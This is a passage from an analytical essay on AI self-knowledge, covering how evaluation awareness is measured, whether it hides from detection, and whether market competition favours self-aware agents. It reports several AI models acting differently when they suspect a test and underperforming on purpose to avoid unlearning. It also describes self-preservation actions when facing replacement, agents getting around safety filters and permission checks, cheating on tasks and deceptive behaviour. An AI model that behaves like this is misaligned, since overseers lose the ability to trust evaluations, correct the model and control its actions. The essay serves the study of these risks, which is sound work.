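Researchers have measured test awareness more closely than most other kinds of self-knowledge because it affects how far they can trust their other results. They mainly measure it by asking a model directly or by counting how often it raises the subject itself. The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) used direct tasks, including telling test inputs from real ones. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* had focused more on models that use facts about themselves without being prompted.

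#### Claude Sonnet 4.5

The two methods gave different results for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model describes an audit in which a second model, acting as investigator, worked from about 400 short scenario descriptions and played the users and tools. In one scenario, the investigator had to try to persuade Sonnet 4.5, using ethical arguments, to copy itself to an outside server. In about 13 per cent of the transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test or refused because it suspected one.

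Two outside organisations tested an early version of Sonnet 4.5 on their own scenarios. The UK AI Security Institute found that it mentioned being in a test unprompted 16.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.5 per cent for Sonnet 4 and 1.6 per cent for Opus 4.1. Apollo Research found unambiguous references to a test in 58 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent for Opus 4.1. But when the Institute asked Sonnet 4.5 to sort situations into tests and real use, it did no better than its predecessors. So the increase may have come mainly from Sonnet 4.5 mentioning its suspicions more readily. Anthropic also points out that most of the scenarios that prompted these remarks would have looked suspicious to a human reader.

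#### Awareness that models don't mention

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the Institute's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5 per cent. Spontaneous remarks about being tested fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent, so anyone who had counted only those remarks would have concluded that awareness was declining.

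Donnelly and colleagues wanted to know whether researchers could detect such silent awareness from a model's internal calculations, so they trained a model whose awareness they could check. They first gave Qwen3.5-27B about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that put § in an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained it on edited examples to stop discussing tests or the § sign in its reasoning.

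The trained model put the sign in 99.7 per cent of its answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, when its instructions identified it as one of the fictional models. In Agentic Misalignment, a safety test that gives a model the chance to commit blackmail or sabotage, it used the sign 0.2 per cent of the time. It seems to have recognised exam questions as a test far more readily than staged office scenarios. It may also have sometimes recognised the office scenarios as tests without using the sign, since the original model had remarked on their purpose in 13.5 per cent of cases.

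Donnelly and colleagues tried three families of detection methods, and none could reliably predict when the sign would appear. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, by contrast, found that a simple classifier applied to the models' internal values could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models. Given one prompt of each type, it would rank them correctly more than 70 per cent of the time. But test prompts differ from ordinary ones in style, and a classifier can pick up that difference even if the model has inferred nothing from it. A developer that tried to remove this kind of knowledge would therefore struggle to confirm that it was gone.

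#### What models do when they suspect a test

Test awareness seems to have had a modest effect on Sonnet 4.5's behaviour. When Anthropic removed the least realistic parts of its audit, test awareness fell by about 25 per cent and misaligned behaviour rose by about 5 per cent. Apollo Research found that the model did not deceive people in any of its tests, while comparison models did so in up to 12 per cent of cases on some tasks. Apollo could not rule out that test awareness partly explained this result, because in at least some cases the model was more honest when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test.

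*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports a stronger effect. In this study, peralice gave two Claude models, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, a task with a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, the instructions began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. These figures come from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a programming task that had exploitable flaws but was not designed as a trap. Its good behaviour in obvious tests is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

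Anthropic's own figures for Mythos 5.2 also show an increase. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that an investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge then scored how far the model's treatment of the situation as a test had shaped its behaviour. The score was high enough to indicate an influence on a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse.

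Suspecting a test could make a model act more safely or less safely. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots, and found signs that they suspected a test in 19 per cent of single-turn episodes with hazardous tasks and visible reasoning, compared with 6 per cent when the model kept acting and seeing the results. Most of the episodes with these signs came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the others. In one episode, though, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, then decided that it was probably expected to pour a liquid, and poured it.

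Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes a 2026 finding by Google DeepMind researchers that when Gemini recognised a scenario as artificial, its behaviour depended on what it thought the scenario was for. It took more unethical actions if it saw the scenario as a puzzle or a hacking exercise. Test awareness can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it would be in use, and in both cases the developer learns less from the test.

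### Knowing about shutdown and wanting to prevent it

People can know exactly who can fire them without trying to prevent it. Likewise, an agent will try to prevent someone from stopping it only if it both knows that they can and has a reason to prevent it. A developer can work on the reason while leaving the knowledge in place.

The UK AI Security Institute placed models in scenarios where they discovered, or were told, that they would be replaced, so every model had the relevant knowledge. According to the 2025 system card, Sonnet 4.5 acted to preserve its current state 1.9 times less often than Sonnet 4 and 3.3 times less often than Opus 4.1. When it did act, it tended to give reasons other than self-preservation, such as doubts about whether the replacement was legitimate, and it often pointed out its own conflict of interest. But Sonnet 4.5 also mentioned tests more often than the other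 models did, and it may have behaved better because it suspected it was being tested.

Apollo Research found a case where knowledge of retraining led to resistance. When Sonnet 4.5 had clues that a high score would lead to "unlearning", training that removes an ability, it sometimes did worse on purpose. A model with no knowledge of retraining would have had no reason to do this. The researchers supplied the clues in the text they gave the model, so filtering its original training data might not have prevented this behavior.

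Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an audit of about 4,100 sessions in which a judge model scored Mythos 5.1's self-preservation separately from its spoken test awareness. The latter was in line with that of earlier models. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or faulty permission checks, and starting helper agents with the checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs. The model did this to finish the user's task and showed no sign of an independent goal. In the audit, it was slightly more willing than Opus 5 to bypass a required approval, but slightly less likely to explore the limits of its permissions without a reason. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence of overeagerness rather than a general wish for control.

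That is only partly reassuring. An agent that cares only about finishing its task still has a reason to avoid being stopped halfway, and one that already works around permission checks might treat a stop command as another obstacle. The developer can train the agent to accept interruption, but this only works if the agent knows enough about shutdown to recognise an interruption and understand roughly what it means. It may also need to know who is entitled to order one, as Ash needed to when a stranger used its owner's name.

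### Poor self-assessment as a safeguard

Barkan and colleagues point out that even an agent's knowledge of its own error rate matters for misuse. A failed step in a cyberattack can give the attacker away, so an agent that can predict its failures is more useful to a criminal. They conclude that models' poor self-assessment currently limits the risk from several kinds of misaligned behaviour.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent wants to steal a password file and that its owner will shut it down after one failed attempt. It can choose among five machines. Its chance of success is 90 per cent on one of them and 10 per cent on each of the other four. An agent that can tell them apart picks the weak machine and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, while one that can't has to pick at random and succeeds 26 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1). If the second agent is overconfident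 and tries anyway, it will probably fail where somebody can see it, which would warn the owner.

The reply is that ignorance causes accidents too. Suppose an honest agent with the same chances has to update the software on all five machines. If it can't tell them apart and tries every one, it will botch 3.7 updates on average. If it can, it updates one machine and asks for help with the other four, and the average falls to 0.1. The skill that helps the thief choose a target also helps the honest agent recognize when to stop.

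Whether better self-assessment would prevent more harm than it enabled depends on how many agents, or their users, intend harm. Anthropic found no overtly malicious actions when it monitored Mythos 5.1, whereas every model Barkan and colleagues tested was overconfident. For agents doing ordinary work today, better self-assessment would therefore probably prevent more harm. That could change for a model that anyone can download and direct at a target, or if one successful attack did more damage than thousands of botched updates. Barkan and colleagues also warn that calibration could improve rapidly in future models, so a safety plan that depends on overconfidence may not work for long.

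## Whether competition selects against self-ignorant agents

Even if a developer can keep the useful kinds of self-knowledge and leave out the dangerous ones, it still needs a reason to do so. One argument is that competition will take the choice away:

1. Self-knowledge makes an agent better at paid work.
2. Buyers choose the agent that works better.
3. Developers copy what sells.
4. Self-ignorant designs therefore lose their customers and disappear.

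The second and third steps roughly describe how software markets work, but the first is true only of some jobs. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions once it could see how many searches it had left, but a harness can often provide the same benefit without informing the agent. Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did worse work when it had a count of its remaining tokens. The fourth step also assumes that the better-informed agent has no drawback large enough to cancel its advantage.

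The argument draws on three older ones, about agency, evolution and the cost of safety. None is mainly about self-knowledge, so each needs some adjustment to apply here.

### Tools and agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen, argues against a proposal to make AI safe by building only tool AIs, which supply information and leave the acting to people. Holden Karnofsky, who introduced the idea, gave Google Maps as an example. Google Maps scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and it has no goal that tricking the driver would serve.

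Branwen thinks agents will outcompete tools for two reasons, and the first is speed. If a person accounts for half the time each decision takes, even an infinitely fast program can only double the pace. The faster the program gets, the larger the person's share of the delay, and the more a buyer gains by removing the person. Something similar happened with accuracy in "advanced chess", where people played with the help of programs. By about 2007, players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

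The second reason has more to do with self-knowledge. An agent can be much more efficient if it chooses which data to learn from and how long to compute. Suppose a program has to find the point between 0 and 1 where the right answer changes from no to yes. With examples chosen at random, it needs about a thousand to locate the point to within a thousandth. If it always asks about the middle of the range still in doubt, it needs only ten, because each answer halves the range. To do this, the program has to keep track of what it doesn't yet know.

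Branwen also rejects the assumption that defines a dualistic agent, writing that there is "no hard Cartesian boundary" between an algorithm and its environment, only layers between the core of the algorithm and the furthest part of the world. The algorithm can do more if it can model and control more of these layers, and an agent's memory and running process are among the nearest. *Tools want to become agents* makes a similar argument about plans. If someone asks an AI for the best plan that uses the resources they control, one of those resources is the AI itself. An AI with no representation of itself would miss every plan that used this resource.

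Branwen adds a short proof that an agent is never worse than a tool, since it can always behave like one by declining to act. By the same reasoning, an agent with self-knowledge is never worse than one without, because it can ignore what it knows. But Branwen's proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Sonnet 4.5 could in principle have ignored its token count, but it sometimes rushed its work instead.

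Branwen names Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) as the opposing view. Drexler argues that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. So far buyers seem to want agents, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives this as the reason AI companies are building them. But Drexler's objection is stronger against the argument about self-knowledge than against the one about agency, because buyers can insist on an agent without caring which part of the product keeps track of its limits. In the search for the cutoff, separate software could keep track of the range and choose each example, and the program learning from those examples would need no information about itself.

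### The safety tax

The researcher Paul Christiano uses the term "alignment tax" for what developers lose by insisting that an AI system be aligned with human values. The term "safety tax" extends the idea to any safer design. In *Current work in AI alignment*, Christiano (2020) discusses reducing the tax by designing algorithms that are easier to align or by aligning existing ones with little loss of performance. The alternative is to get developers to accept the tax, either by persuading them one at a time or by arranging for a group to accept it together.

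For a self-ignorant agent, the tax is the value lost because it does some work worse, plus the cost of any harness that compensates. The tax depends on which kind of self-knowledge the agent lacks. In the experiment on web searches, a developer that withheld the budget count would have given up 2.5 of every 12.8 correct answers, or about a fifth, and gained almost no safety. A developer that withheld a coding agent's process ID might reduce the tax to almost nothing by adding a guard to the harness to stop the agent from ending its own process.

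Christiano also distinguishes intent alignment, meaning that a system is trying to do what people want, from competence. Self-ignorance compensates for doubts about an agent's intentions by limiting its competence. If developers found a reliable way to train agents to accept being switched off, they would have little reason to keep them ignorant of the switch, even without any competition. Ignorance therefore has to keep the loss of capability tolerable, and it also has to sacrifice less capability or be more dependable than other ways of making an agent safe.

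The word "tax" also assumes that the safer design is worse for the buyer, which is the main weakness of applying the idea here. Misbehaving agents harm customers too, and some customers will pay to avoid them. The tax can even be negative, as when Sonnet 4.5 did better work after Cognition hid its real token limit. Competition would spread a design like that without any help from people concerned about safety.

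### Selection among designs

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the most general version of the argument. Natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, since developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and drop the ones that don't sell. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), competition between developers therefore determines which characteristics become common.

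A trait can spread when rivals copy it. In Hendrycks's example, Google Chrome attracted users with features that Internet Explorer lacked, and Microsoft eventually replaced Internet Explorer with a browser based on the same technology as Chrome.

Hendrycks cites the Price equation, which describes how the frequency of a trait changes over time. For a trait that a design either has or lacks, and always passes on, it reduces to

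change in p = p(1 − p)a / (1 + pa)

where p is the share of designs with the trait and a is how much faster they spread. Suppose 10 per cent of agents have some kind of self-knowledge and these spread 10 per cent faster. After one generation, their share is about 10.9 per cent. It takes about 46 generations to reach 90 per cent. With an advantage of 50 per cent, it takes about 11. If a harness gives ignorant agents most of the same benefit and the advantage falls to 1 per cent, it takes more than 400. For products that come out a few times a year, an advantage that small hardly matters. Hendrycks expects generations to become far shorter once AI systems modify themselves, possibly hundreds or thousands an hour, and then even a small advantage could decide the outcome quickly.

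AI developers have also previously given up a safety property to get a more capable system. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and soon surpassed such programs, but nobody could read its reasons for a move. Hendrycks argues that developers gave up this transparency because they were competing on performance.

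One of Hendrycks's examples suggests that selection might remove the safety benefit of self-ignorance without removing the ignorance. An AI system that is tightly integrated into a company's daily operations is more likely to survive than one that is easy to switch off, because switching it off is inconvenient. This is selfish in Hendrycks's sense, which describes what a system does, not what it intends, so it requires no self-model. For example, a coding agent might habitually write scripts that other programs come to depend on. Its owner would then hesitate to replace it, even though the agent had no representation of being replaced. Self-ignorance removes an agent's motive to resist shutdown, but the owner's reluctance has the same effect as resistance would.

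#### Breeders and wild animals

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets the three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, yet people have bred many of them to be obedient and gentle by keeping aggressive dogs from reproducing. Selection produces selfish animals in the wild because nobody chooses which ones reproduce. When a breeder chooses, the result depends on what the breeder wants, and developers similarly control which AI systems get copied. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that are true only when nobody is choosing.

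They reply to the point about competition with two other dangerous technologies, aviation and nuclear power. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, partly because passengers cared about safety and partly because of regulation. The Lockerbie bombing in 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although early critics had predicted that competition would gradually lower its standards.

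Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that these examples fit AI only in part. An engineer can list the main ways a reactor fails, but a general-purpose AI system can fail in too many ways to list. Its makers also don't fully understand how it works, though Boudry and Friederich answer that breeders tamed dogs without understanding genetics. But a breeder can usually see whether a dog bites, while developers judge an agent largely by tests, and an agent that recognises tests may behave differently outside them. Boudry and Friederich consider a similar case, in which an agent works out what its developers are selecting for and hides its selfishness. They object that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. That is a fair reply about where selfishness comes from, but it doesn't help a developer detect a flaw that training has already produced by some other route.

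On self-knowledge, Boudry and Friederich are closer to Hendrycks. They report that many expect developers to have strong incentives to build situationally aware systems, because such systems will be much more powerful. Breeding for obedience doesn't conflict with this, since a well-trained guide dog knows a good deal about who gives it orders. In *Why AI is not about to go feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry also calls the assumptions about how cognition and motivation are coupled "contested". They therefore disagree with Hendrycks mostly about what a self-informed agent would want, and they give little reason to expect self-ignorant agents to survive.

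### A model of the developer's choice

A simple model shows how these pressures might balance. The numbers are invented and the model is only an illustration.

Suppose self-knowledge adds value g to an agent's work. A harness gives an ignorant agent a share h of that value, at a cost k. Self-knowledge also adds an expected harm D, of which the developer bears a share f through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. The developer then compares

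gain from self-knowledge = g − fD

gain from ignorance with a harness = hg − k

and chooses the self-informed agent when

(1 − h)g + k > fD

The left side is what the harness fails to recover plus what the harness costs. The following results use g = 10 and D = 20.

| Harness | h | k | Left side | Self-informed agent wins when f is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Moderate | 0.7 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |
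| Good | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.075 |

With the moderate harness, a developer that bears 10 per cent of the harm (f = 0.1) chooses the self-informed agent, and one that bears 30 per cent chooses the ignorant one. The self-informed agent is a bad choice for society as a whole in both cases, because it adds 10 in value and 20 in harm. At f = 0.1, replacing the moderate harness with the good one makes the ignorant agent more profitable, so a better harness can change the developer's choice without any new law.

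There are several kinds of self-knowledge, but the model treats them as one. Knowing the remaining budget does almost no harm, so D is near zero and the informed agent wins at any f. For other kinds, the result depends on the job. Suppose that knowing its own process is worth 1 to a coding agent, that a guard recovers 95 per cent of this at a cost of 0.1, and that the expected harm is 3. The informed agent wins only if f is below 0.05. For an agent that runs a company's servers, the same knowledge might be worth 6, and a harness might recover half of that at a cost of 1. If the expected harm is 8, the informed agent wins whenever f is below 0.5. On these figures, a developer that bore a fifth of the harm (f = 0.2) would sell a self-ignorant coding agent and a self-informed server agent.

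The model also assumes that ignorance costs nothing, but AI models seem to pick up some self-knowledge by default. Keeping it out might mean filtering the training data or giving up some reasoning ability. If that costs 3, the threshold with the moderate harness rises from 0.2 to (3 + 1 + 3)/20 = 0.35. This added cost matters most for test awareness. Hardly any customer pays for test awareness, so g is close to zero, but agents may have it anyway because it is difficult to remove.

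A harness can also make a self-informed agent less dangerous, for instance by limiting its permissions. Suppose both agents run in the moderate harness, and it reduces D from 20 to 5. Both now use the harness, so its cost k cancels out, and the self-informed agent wins when 5f is less than 3, which means f is below 0.6. Better outside tools could therefore favour either design, depending on whether they replace self-knowledge or restrain an agent that has it, making that agent safer to sell.

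D is an average, so an expected harm of 20 could be a small loss every month or a one in 10,000 chance of a loss of 200,000. In the second case, a developer worth 10,000 can't pay more than 5 per cent of the damage, whatever a court orders. Its f is therefore at most 0.05, which is low enough for the self-informed agent to win with every harness in the table.

### What buyers are paying for

Nobody has measured g, h or D for a commercial agent, but there is evidence about the kind of work buyers want. OpenAI is one of the heaviest users of its own agents, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how its researchers use them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day in October, at list prices. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold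 increase, and more than two thirds of the researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once.

At that rate of spending, even a slightly better sense of budget is valuable. An agent that wastes a tenth of its tokens loses the median researcher $240 a day, or $60,000 over 250 working days. Buyers will want to recover that money, but they save the same amount whether the agent or a harness detects the waste.

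The success rates also suggest a market for agents that can predict their own failures. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. An agent that could identify in advance the tasks it would fail would save its users a lot of checking. However, The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed, so part of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. If so, researchers are already predicting some of the failures that the agents cannot predict themselves.

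Outside OpenAI, people are also giving agents longer jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Longer jobs raise the value of self-knowledge, because they fill the context window, cause more compactions and leave more time for an early mistake to spread.

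But growth was fastest among people other than software developers, the product's original audience. Somebody who uses an agent to review contracts needs it to remember its instructions and admit when it is unsure, but doesn't need it to know which process it is. Johnston and colleagues also found that 26.6 per cent of users had used "skills", shareable instructions for complex workflows. Like a harness, a skill can give the agent something it would otherwise have to work out.

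Personal agents have an even wider market. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. CNA reported in October that more than ten million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's rival, Muse, in a month and a half. An agent with access to someone's inbox and bank card should keep track of what it has spent and which instructions still apply. It also needs to tell its owner from an impostor, which comes close to knowing who can control it. A harness could do much of this with spending limits and passwords.

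#### Leaving an agent to work overnight

The clearest statement of what a buyer wants comes from Cognition, which makes Devin. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Silas Alberti, Cognition's research lead, says he asked Claude Fable 5 to keep working until morning and found it had made real progress for eight hours. Earlier models could stay on a task for a few minutes, or perhaps an hour. On the hardest part of Cognition's benchmark, Fable 5 scored about 30 per cent, and the previous Opus model about 10 per cent.

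Alberti also valued a kind of self-assessment. Earlier models confidently reported the first plausible cause of a fault and stopped, so engineers learned to ignore them. Fable 5 found the underlying cause and reported what remained uncertain, which Alberti credits with rebuilding trust. This is a customer story on the seller's website, so it was unlikely to be critical. Still, it describes a buyer who noticed that an agent could recognise the limits of its own findings and was more willing to rely on it as a result.

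Cognition also hid Sonnet 4.5's real limit from the model. The company seems to want an agent to know more or less about itself depending on which produces better work. This preference fits the first step of the selection argument only when self-knowledge improves the work.

#### Developers as their own customers

AI companies also want agents to build the next AI system, a job in which dangerous self-knowledge is especially useful. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to The Rundown AI, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision, and the measure relies partly on ratings by Claude. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

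A developer that filtered its training data as Cam proposes would probably keep an unfiltered model for this work and sell the filtered one to the public. Competition might then preserve self-ignorance in the products for sale while removing it from the agents that work most closely on their own successors. Those agents' understanding of training and oversight would also matter most if something went wrong.

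This demand doesn't show that self-ignorant agents lose customers. Agents have kept gaining users despite being overconfident. This may be because buyers don't care much about calibration or because no seller offers a much better-calibrated alternative, and the sales figures are consistent with both explanations.

### Pressure in the other direction

Some pressure against self-knowledge comes from buyers, who avoid agents that it makes worse. Anthropic does not insert the token count for its newer models, and they have kept selling. The selection argument predicts that useful self-knowledge will spread, but this item became rarer after being common for a while. Changes in the surrounding software, such as automatic compaction, can make a piece of self-knowledge less valuable even if it never did harm.

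Developers also sometimes hold back a capable product. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. This is direct evidence that a developer will give up sales for safety, at least for a time. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the tests delayed a product and may have changed its successor. This is roughly how Boudry and Friederich expect a breeder to behave. A company with less money or weaker standards might have released the first model.

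#### Liability and regulation

Liability affects competition through f. If a developer has to pay for more of the harm its agents do, a dangerous design has to earn more to be worth selling. Boudry and Friederich count liability law, along with regulation and customers' concern for safety, among the forces that can stop competition from making a technology more dangerous. Branwen concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but maintains that there will always be pressure to adopt them.

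Liability would probably discourage self-knowledge less than it discourages harm in general. A court can establish that an agent deleted a customer's database, but it would struggle to show that the agent did so because it knew too much about itself. Many accidents, such as those of Copilot's agent and Ash, happened because an agent knew too little about itself. A developer liable for such accidents would have a reason to give its agents more self-knowledge or a better harness. Liability would favour ignorance only where the harm came from resistance or deception, and those cases are harder to detect and prove.

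Slower development would have a different effect. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made more detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

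A slowdown by itself only spreads the same selection over a longer time. In the earlier example, doubling the length of each generation would still leave 46 generations. Researchers could use the extra time to build better harnesses or find out which kinds of self-knowledge are dangerous. Rules that bind every developer would do more, because all developers would bear the safety tax and none would lose customers over it. But a rule against dangerous self-knowledge would need a test that detects it, and a model may be aware that it is being tested without mentioning it. Inspectors could more easily check what a developer controls directly, such as the facts a harness supplies to an agent and the permissions it grants.

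### Whether self-knowledge has decided a sale

The selection argument would be much stronger if a customer had chosen one agent over another because of what it knew about itself. Cognition's praise for Fable 5 is the nearest case, but that model could also work for much longer and scored about three times as high on Cognition's benchmark, so Alberti would presumably have wanted it anyway. Sonnet 4.5 was advertised as having a form of self-knowledge, but it was also better at programming than its predecessor. In both cases the self-knowledge came with a generally better model, so neither sale shows what a customer would have paid for it separately.

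The opposite case would be a developer withholding an agent because it knew too much about itself. The reported reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra concern its behaviour, so it isn't an example. An agent may need some self-knowledge to deceive its testers, but OpenAI could have objected to the deception without considering what knowledge made it possible. Anthropic has published measurements of test awareness for several models and still released them. The evidence therefore doesn't show that self-knowledge by itself has ever decided whether a developer sold an agent or a customer bought one.

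A developer could test whether competition selects against self-ignorant agents by offering two versions of the same model at the same price, both in the best harness available. One version would lack a single item, such as a budget count or detailed knowledge of how the company trains its models. If customers in ordinary jobs could not tell the versions apart, ignorance of that item would put the developer at little competitive disadvantage. Filtering training data, as Cam proposes, could produce such a pair.
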